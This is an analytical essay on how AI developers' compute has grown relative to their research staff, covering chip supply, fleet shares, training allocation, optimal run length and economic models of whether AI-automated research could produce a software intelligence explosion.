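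Earlier in the year, Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of the newer Colossus 2 from xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, a quarter of what Anthropic probably had at the end of 2025. The price is up to $15 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's entire compute bill for 2025. The deal is an example of what Hernandez described, a company with money getting a large amount of existing computing power much faster than anyone could build it. It isn't strictly repurposing, because both companies use the machine for AI.

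Such deals depend on owners who are willing to rent out their machines. The large cloud companies increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor, and it has had trouble getting enough capacity from them, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026). Partly for this reason, it has begun leasing data centres of its own.

### Power, memory and chip factories

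A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, but paying for one doesn't guarantee a grid connection. Anthropic warned investors that permits, legal challenges and supply problems could cause delays, and that chips and data-centre equipment could run short (UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026)). In June 2026 the American energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. The order shows that the regulator saw a problem with the rules, but it doesn't show how many gigawatts of AI capacity were waiting to connect.

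Chipmakers can respond faster by making more AI chips on their existing production lines. By the end of 2025 they had sold AI chips with computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, roughly three times the total a year earlier. If a new factory takes four to five years, one commissioned after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 could not have delivered chips before late 2026. So essentially all of these chips came from factories that already existed or were already planned at the time of the release, including upgraded ones.

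Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That was 65%, or about 315,000 chips, more than in the second quarter. The combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled, and on a logarithmic scale the larger number of chips accounts for 72% of that increase and faster chips for the rest. A chip factory takes longer than three months to build, so the additional chips came from lines that had been making something else, from upgrades that had just been completed, or from stock. Shipment figures don't show how many came from each source, because they don't include the phone or gaming chips that a factory would otherwise have made.

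AI chips also need a fast type of memory called high-bandwidth memory. Its share of the chips' component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026. The share could have risen because memory became scarce and expensive or because designers put more of it on each chip, so the rise doesn't measure how much production memory makers moved from ordinary computers and phones to AI.

Factories can make more AI chips by switching production lines from other products, but only while those products still take up a large part of the factory. If AI chips are 5% of a factory's output, it can make twenty times as many without expanding, but if they are already 50%, it can only double them. Epoch AI thinks existing factories may no longer be enough once a single company's compute is worth $300 billion, because that company would need tens or hundreds of millions of GPUs. TSMC, the Taiwanese company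 that makes Nvidia's chips, produced one to two million H100s in 2024.

### The largest developers' share of the world's AI chips

An AI company can also grow by taking a larger share of the AI chips that exist. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates how much the five developers with the most compute had for training, research and inference together. It converts different chips into H100s by their peak speed with 8-bit numbers:

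| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The figure for OpenAI is fairly solid because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Together with more efficient chips, this gave its fleet about 17 times as much computing power. An estimate based on spending gives almost the same result for the end of 2025. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are much less certain, because outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their chips between AI research, advertising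 and, at Google, cloud customers.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the roughly 16 million probably in operation. Much of the rest ran smaller companies' models, image and video generators, or the systems that choose posts and advertisements. In 2025 OpenAI's computing power quadrupled while the world's tripled. On a logarithmic scale, 79% of OpenAI's increase came from growth in the world's AI hardware and 21% from OpenAI's larger share of it. Before 2018, using a larger share of the world's hardware contributed much more to the growth of the largest training runs.

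Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute keeps growing fourfold a year while the total grows threefold, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could keep growing fourfold a year only if the world's total did too. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres would then have to more than double every year. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of the world's current economic output.

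### Inference, experiments and final runs

Final training runs use a small part of a company's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 10%, went on the final runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and other research. The final runs made up 7% of OpenAI's total compute bill of $6.8 billion.

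OpenAI could in principle have multiplied its training compute by ten without renting another chip, but only by giving up all its experiments. That would have been self-defeating, because its researchers use experiments to find out what to do in the final run. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a hypothetical leading company in 2027 with largely automated research spends 20% of its compute on training runs, 20% on generating training data and 35% on experiments. Raising the share spent on training runs from 7% to 20% would multiply training compute by less than three.

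How quickly a company uses up this reserve depends on how fast its fleet's computing power grows. OpenAI's compute grew 2.2-fold in dollar value but fourfold in computing power, because chips also improved. Suppose final runs start at 10% of a company's research compute, research keeps the same share of the fleet, and training compute grows fivefold a year. If the fleet's computing power grows fourfold a year, final runs would take seven years to reach half the research compute, so most of the growth in training compute could come from new machines. If it grows only 2.2-fold a year, they would reach half within two years. That is similar to Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that companies could keep up fivefold growth for another one to two years by shifting compute to training.

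OpenAI could also use chips from inference, which took about half its compute in 2025 and a smaller share in 2024. At Anthropic the balance moved the other way. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) compares the first half of 2026 with the same months of 2025:

| Anthropic's compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
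| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8× |
| Serving customers | up to $1.02 billion | up to $2.38 billion | 2.3× |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion | 4.9× |

The increase in the total accounts for 84% of the growth in the last row, and the shift away from serving customers accounts for the other 16%. The category includes Anthropic employees' use of Claude for their own work, so training and research alone may have grown more slowly. The category is already 66% of the total, so further shifts within the same total could increase it by at most a factor of 1.5.

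Anthropic would run into a financial limit long before that. In those six months it earned $16.3 billion while using at most $2.38 billion of compute to serve paying customers, or about $7 for each dollar of compute. Customers already wanted more than it could supply, so each dollar of compute moved from them to training would probably have cost it several dollars in lost sales.

The same arithmetic applies at Meta. Outside estimates for mid-2025 split its AI compute about equally between developing its most advanced models and recommending posts or ads. Moving all of it to model development would only roughly double the compute available for that work, and Meta's main business would stop working.

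### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Post-training then adapts it to its intended work, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September of that year, researchers found ways to use much more reinforcement learning productively, which produced models that reason at length before answering. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining by a factor of about ten without losing performance. In its round-number example, a model like GPT-4.5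 might cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a developer could match its performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training.

This explains how OpenAI could release GPT-5 in August 2025 as its best model although it had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. By contrast, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each used around 100 times as much as the previous generation. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, high-quality data and time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Developing GPT-5 probably still took more compute in total than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

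Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If pretraining stays the same and post-training starts at a hundredth of it, the totals develop like this:

| Months | Post-training compute (pretraining = 1) | Total | Post-training's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 12 | 10 | 11 | 91% |

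In the first eight months, post-training compute grows a hundredfold, but total training compute only doubles. A company can do this with chips it already has, by taking a few from experiments or by pretraining a smaller model. In the next four months, post-training grows another tenfold and the total grows 5.5-fold. Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year, and no company's fleet grows nearly that fast. So once post-training uses about as much compute as pretraining, it can grow only about as fast as total training compute.

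In September 2025 Epoch AI expected the fast phase to last not much more than another year. It predicted that training compute would then start growing again and that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. The figures in the table are calculated from an estimated growth rate, not measured by any company, so reinforcement learning's actual share in the models of 2026 can't be read from them. The share also depends on whether one includes the compute a large model uses to write training data for a smaller one. That compute could reasonably count towards the smaller model's training, but estimates usually leave it out.

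### How long a run can usefully last

Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute after 2018, but Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around May 2027. The 90% interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029.

The limit exists because a developer who waits can start with better chips and better algorithms. Suppose that a model has to be ready on a fixed date and the developer chooses when to start. A run of length L gets L years of computing, but with the methods and hardware of L years before the deadline. If the two together improve at a continuous rate r, the result is proportional to

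L × e^(−rL)

which is largest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold, so r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Other lengths compare with it as follows:

| Length of run | Result compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
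| 18 months | 70% |

A developer gains a good deal by lengthening a training run from three months to six, but only another 6% by going from six to nearly nine, so the incentive to lengthen runs may fade well before 2027. But a developer would lose little by training for a year, and some company may have a reason to try it. Faster progress in algorithms would shorten the best length. Epoch AI's interval for the best length is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

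If training runs stopped getting 1.4 times longer each year and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. To make up the difference, companies would have to add chips faster, by building faster or by spreading one run over several sites.

### Whether training compute still grows fivefold a year

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. But in July 2026, the largest training run it knew of was still that of Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, about 25 times as many as GPT-4, which amounts to fourfold growth a year between the two. If Epoch's trend had continued, some company would have trained a model with 2 to 3 × 10^27 operations by July 2026.

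A model may have been trained with 2.5 × 10^27 operations, but Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025 because their developers keep the details private. Enough hardware was available. Such a run would occupy about 720,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilization, which was about a fifth of OpenAI's fleet in mid-2026 if that fleet kept quadrupling every year. The largest single data centre has grown a little more slowly than the trend, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year (Epoch AI).

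But companies with enough chips for a record run may have preferred to use them for other things. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the largest runs kept to the trend. Better post-training made up for the smaller runs. Safety concerns can also delay a run. Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

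The leading companies' fleets were therefore still growing three- to fourfold a year in 2026. The growth of their largest training runs since mid-2025 is less certain and could be anything from almost nothing to fivefold.

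## What the gap between compute growth and researcher growth implies

A company can get a better model by training a larger version of one it already knows how to build, or by finding a better way to train. Training a larger version takes mostly money. The company buys or rents more chips, and a fairly small team adapts the software, as when Meta's engineers went from 128 GPUs per run to 4,000. Finding a better method takes researchers, who have to come up with ideas and test them in experiments. Hernandez drew a similar distinction, telling Koehler and colleagues that some systems were better because of their data or algorithms, while others seemed better mostly because someone had scaled them up.

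*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute required for a given result by two thirds each year, so each chip can do the work of three. If training compute also grows fivefold, the combined effect is a 15-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, larger runs account for 59% of that increase and better algorithms for the other 41%. If researchers found nothing new for a year, the growth from larger runs could continue for as long as companies could pay for it. The two contributions are hard to separate, though. Another estimate cited in the paper puts algorithmic progress at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, so some new methods may help only in large runs.

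A public contest gives an idea of how much human work better methods take. Participants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work. At that rate, the 33-fold gain took about 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work for one person. Most of the hours went into ideas that didn't work. METR calls its estimate very uncertain.

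### Ten times the chips and 1.5 times the people

How much a shortage of researchers matters depends on how well compute can replace them. Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights, it is

R = (½ K^r + ½ L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here R is the total research input, K the compute and L the number of researchers, all relative to their starting levels. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company minimizing its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. The two are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits what the other can contribute.

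In a typical year between 2012 and 2018, compute grew roughly tenfold, while the number of researchers grew roughly 1.5-fold if it rose as fast as the number of machine-learning papers.

| Elasticity | Research input | Gain from then doubling compute | Gain from then doubling researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no replacement) | 1.5× | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2.6× | 7% | 77% |
| 1 | 3.9× | 41% | 41% |
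| 2 | 4.8× | 69% | 24% |

At elasticity 0, each researcher can use only a fixed amount of compute, so the extra chips add nothing to research. At 0.5, the tenfold increase helps, but even an unlimited number of chips would raise research input only to 3. A field in this position should pay a lot for people and use its spare chips for larger training runs. At elasticity 2, companies can make up for a shortage of researchers by buying compute. For example, Google's first architecture search, a project with two authors, used 800 GPUs to try out network designs.

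The differences grow over time. Three such years in a row would multiply research input by about 7 at elasticity 0.5, by 58 at elasticity 1 and by 280 at elasticity 2.

The gap has been much narrower inside the leading companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that these companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. If compute grows 3.3-fold and staff 2.5-fold, research input grows between 2.8- and 2.9-fold at every elasticity from 0.5 to 2. The elasticity will start to matter when the companies can no longer hire that fast. That can't be many years away, because they recruit from a pool that is growing much more slowly.

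### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared each company's research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, companies used much more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58. At that elasticity, a company would use about six times as much compute per employee if the relative price of labour doubled.

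As models grow, researchers may need larger experiments, because a method that works in a small model can fail in a large one. They therefore also tried measuring the compute input as the number of experiments the size of the company's largest training runs that its research compute could run, instead of the number of operations. The estimated elasticity was then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that neither input can replace the other.

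The two results differ because a unit of compute became cheaper while a full-size experiment became more expensive. If computing per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year and the compute used in training runs grows fivefold a year, the price of a full-size experiment rises about 3.6-fold a year.

This choice can matter more than the elasticity. If the company with ten times the compute and 1.5 times the researchers also uses ten times the compute for each training run, it can run only as many full-size experiments as before. Its research input then rises only about 1.2-fold, whether the elasticity is 0.5, 1 or 2. If its researchers learn to draw the same conclusions from experiments a tenth of the size, it can run ten times as many useful experiments, and the figures in the table apply again.

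The data can't show which definition is right. They include only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The staff numbers don't separate researchers from other employees, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The figures for research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio were constant, but a fixed ratio also means that the number of full-size experiments never changes in the data. The estimate of −0.10 therefore reflects how headcount moved with prices and training compute, and contains no independent evidence about experiments.

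The estimate of 2.58 is also not very stable. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of such checks as similar, but 0.89 is below 1, while the other two estimates are above it.

Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, an input's share of the budget equals the percentage gain in research from 1% more of that input. Staff made up 29% to 49% of development costs for the four models with estimates, so 10% more staff would yield roughly 3% to 5% more research. Compute would account for the rest.

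By the time of GPT-4, companies were spending more than half of their budgets on compute, which is hard to reconcile with a low elasticity of substitution between raw compute and researchers. GPT-4 used about 40 million times as much compute as AlexNet, and its list of contributors was about 95 times as long. If compute and researchers mattered equally in 2012, and research compute grew in proportion to training compute, compute's share of budgets should have fallen to almost zero at an elasticity of 0.5, or to about 7% at 0.83. If the relevant input is instead the number of full-size experiments, and that number stayed constant, an elasticity of 0.83 implies a share of about 71%, at the top of the observed range. The budgets are therefore consistent with either an elasticity near 1 for raw compute or a lower one for full-size experiments.

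### How far more researchers could speed up progress

The same formula also applies to the opposite case, a field that suddenly has plenty of researchers but no additional chips. AI systems that do research could create this situation. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson's report for the funder Open Philanthropy, models how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Progress in the model depends on effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with the quality of the algorithms. The model also assumes that AI systems take over part of the research along the way and speed up the rest.

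Davidson's best guess was that full automation would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% stage. Getting there would take 5.7 years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, or two years if it grew a hundredfold a year, which he thought possible. He gave a 15% chance that the whole transition would take less than a year, even without a sudden breakthrough. These estimates depend heavily on the 10,000-fold gap, which nobody could measure because it is a judgement about tasks that no AI system could do at the time.

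The main objection was that experiments need compute however many researchers there are. Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion would be a period in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without any new hardware. If compute stays fixed and the number of researchers rises without limit, the equal-weight formula gives a maximum speed of progress:

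| Elasticity | Highest speed, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0.67 | 4× |
| 0.71 | 6× |
| 0.83 | 32× |
| 0.87 | about 100× |
| 0.91 | about 1,000× |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Estimates for the wider economy mostly lie between about 0.45 and 0.87. Davidson thinks the figure for AI research is higher, probably between 0.83 and 1. He finds a limit of ten times today's speed implausibly low for an unlimited supply of extremely capable researchers, who could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, and speed up every part of the software. Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute estimate is too imprecise to test his view, because its standard error of 0.34 is larger than the difference between a value that implies a maximum of four times today's speed and one that implies no maximum.

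He gives several reasons to distrust the economic estimates. The estimates come from settings such as manufacturing, where the ratio of labour to capital varied only by a factor of about two, while automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but automated researchers might also be smarter and faster. In a small survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

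In one of his arguments, he points out that the largest training runs had grown much more over the previous ten years than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer full-size experiments at the end than at the start. If such experiments were essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is a fair point about the years before 2018, but the research workforce was also growing and may have made up for the drop in experiments. Since then, the largest run's share of the world's AI hardware has hardly changed, so recent years are a much weaker test of whether full-size experiments are essential.

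Davidson gave a 10% to 40% chance that software alone would raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year, and called these numbers very tentative. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress at recent rates into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

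### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help find better algorithms. This feedback sustains the acceleration if each improvement leads to a larger one.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that a 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms raises the score by 6.5 points. They also assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which implies that in the long run efficiency rises by the same percentage as effort. The loop then sustains itself if each point raises research productivity by about 15%, because 6.5 points would then raise it 2.7-fold.

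The actual figure seems to be about 9% or less. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the figure is just over 4% per point.

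Even so, the conclusion depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the estimates they collect range widely. Changing only that number gives these thresholds:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5× | 18% |
| 3× | 15% |
| 3.5× | 13% |
| 10× | 7% |

The tenfold estimate covers all of model development, while the threefold estimate covers only pretraining. If the tenfold estimate is right, a productivity gain of 9% per point would be enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. With fivefold growth in effort and threefold progress in algorithms, it would be about 22%.

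Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's co-authors, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the latest models may be contributing more per point.

An acceleration could also start and then fade. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a step that AI systems are good at optimizing, and half from a step they can't improve. Cutting the cost of the first step by a factor of ten would cut the total by a factor of 1.8, and making that step free would only halve the total. Some steps also have a natural limit. If software uses 50% of a chip's peak speed, optimization can at most double that.

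Revenue creates another feedback loop, in which more capable models earn money that pays for more chips, which are used to train even more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues think this effect is already obvious within individual companies. Money doesn't add researchers nearly as easily as it adds chips, so if AI systems can't do the research themselves, the loop widens the gap between compute and researchers.

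### Turning chips into researchers

If AI systems can do research, a company can use the input it has plenty of to replace the one it lacks. Whitfill and Wu write the total research workforce as

L = H + A × K_inf / c

Suppose a company with 5,000 human researchers (H) sets aside 100,000 H100s to run AI researchers (K_inf), and each AI researcher needs five H100s at the starting algorithm quality (c). The company gains 20,000 AI researchers. If the quality of the algorithms (A) then improves enough to cut the compute per AI researcher to a third, the company can run 60,000 on the same chips. The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that the effective workforce of each leading company will rise from a few thousand to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands.

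That wouldn't speed up research by the same factor. If a workforce grew 40-fold, from 5,000 to 200,000, and experimental compute stayed the same, research input would double at elasticity 0.5, rise 4.5-fold at 0.83 and rise 6.3-fold at 1. AI researchers also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. A company whose compute has grown tenfold might use half of it for experiments and half for AI researchers. If the AI researchers made its workforce five times as large, experimental compute and workforce would both have grown fivefold, so research input would rise fivefold at every elasticity. That is more than any figure in the table for tenfold compute and 1.5 times the people.

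The formula assumes that AI can do everything a researcher does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes an economic model in which people must still do some tasks. In the model, better technology lets each chip do more research work and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out the compute for experiments and training, so it can't show whether the need for that compute would hold research back.

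Nearly all the evidence about AI's share of research comes from AI companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based these figures on ratings made by its own models.

Even taken at face value, 26% would increase the pace of work only fairly modestly. If people could hand over that share completely and spend all their time on the rest, they would get through 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much. They would have to hand over 50% to double their pace and 90% to raise it tenfold. The total effect could be larger because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, but supervising it takes time. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace, which is consistent with this estimate.

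OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still direct the work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. So the system saves researchers time but can't yet replace one who works alone.

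OpenAI's researchers use AI much more than they did. In an OpenAI chart reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily AI spending rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the speed contest, $600 would pay for four hours of human work. But the chart measures only spending, and a researcher can spend $600 a day on agents that mostly fail.

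Cunningham and colleagues also quote an OpenAI figure that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI gave up other uses of those chips to run the agents, which suggests it values their work.

The gains from AI look smaller the closer a measure is to finished research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write whole files. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But staff estimated that they were only about four times as productive, and technical workers in a METR survey estimated 1.4 to 2 times. AI agents have made only small contributions to the contest to train a small language model faster,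 which requires improvements in method.

AI systems have therefore begun to narrow the gap, mostly by writing code and doing tasks that people define. Choosing which experiments to run may be harder to automate, but AI systems show signs of progress there too. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, the company's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models.

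### Could a new method scale up overnight?

Hernandez describes a world full of chips doing other work, which suggests that developers could scale up a new training method very quickly once someone showed that it worked. The fastest scenarios in Davidson's 2023 model also depend on companies quickly using a much larger fraction of the world's chips for training. One objection is that nearly all AI chips are now in use, so anyone who wants them must outbid their current users.

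The stock of AI chips limits how large such a jump can be. At 40% utilization for 100 days, OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed about 6 × 10^27 operations, or 12 times as many as Grok 4's training run. All the world's AI chips could have performed about 110 times as many as that run. At fivefold growth a year, training compute takes about a year and a half to grow 12-fold and almost three years to grow 110-fold. A jump of that size would still be dramatic, but there was far more room in the years after AlexNet, when the largest run's share of the world's hardware could grow several thousandfold and remain tiny.

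Even the 12-fold jump would require the company to shut down everything else it does. Taking chips from other companies would also be expensive, because Anthropic, for example, earns several times what it spends on the compute that serves its customers. Companies would first give up less profitable uses, such as free services and speculative experiments. Rental prices were already rising in 2026 without any sudden change in training methods, and they would rise much further if several companies rushed to get chips at once. Some of the chips would also lack the fast connections that a large training run needs.

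A training method that uses little compute at first can grow suddenly. Reinforcement learning for language models initially used so little that developers could expand it a hundredfold on chips they already controlled.

New software can also make every installed chip more useful. If a method lets a company train or run the same model with a third of the compute, a fleet of 1.74 million H100-equivalents can do the work of 5.2 million. No user has to give up a chip, and the company may need only weeks to make the change, compared with a year or more for a new data centre. The larger the fleet, the more compute the improvement frees. The company could use that compute for a larger training run, more experiments or more AI researchers.
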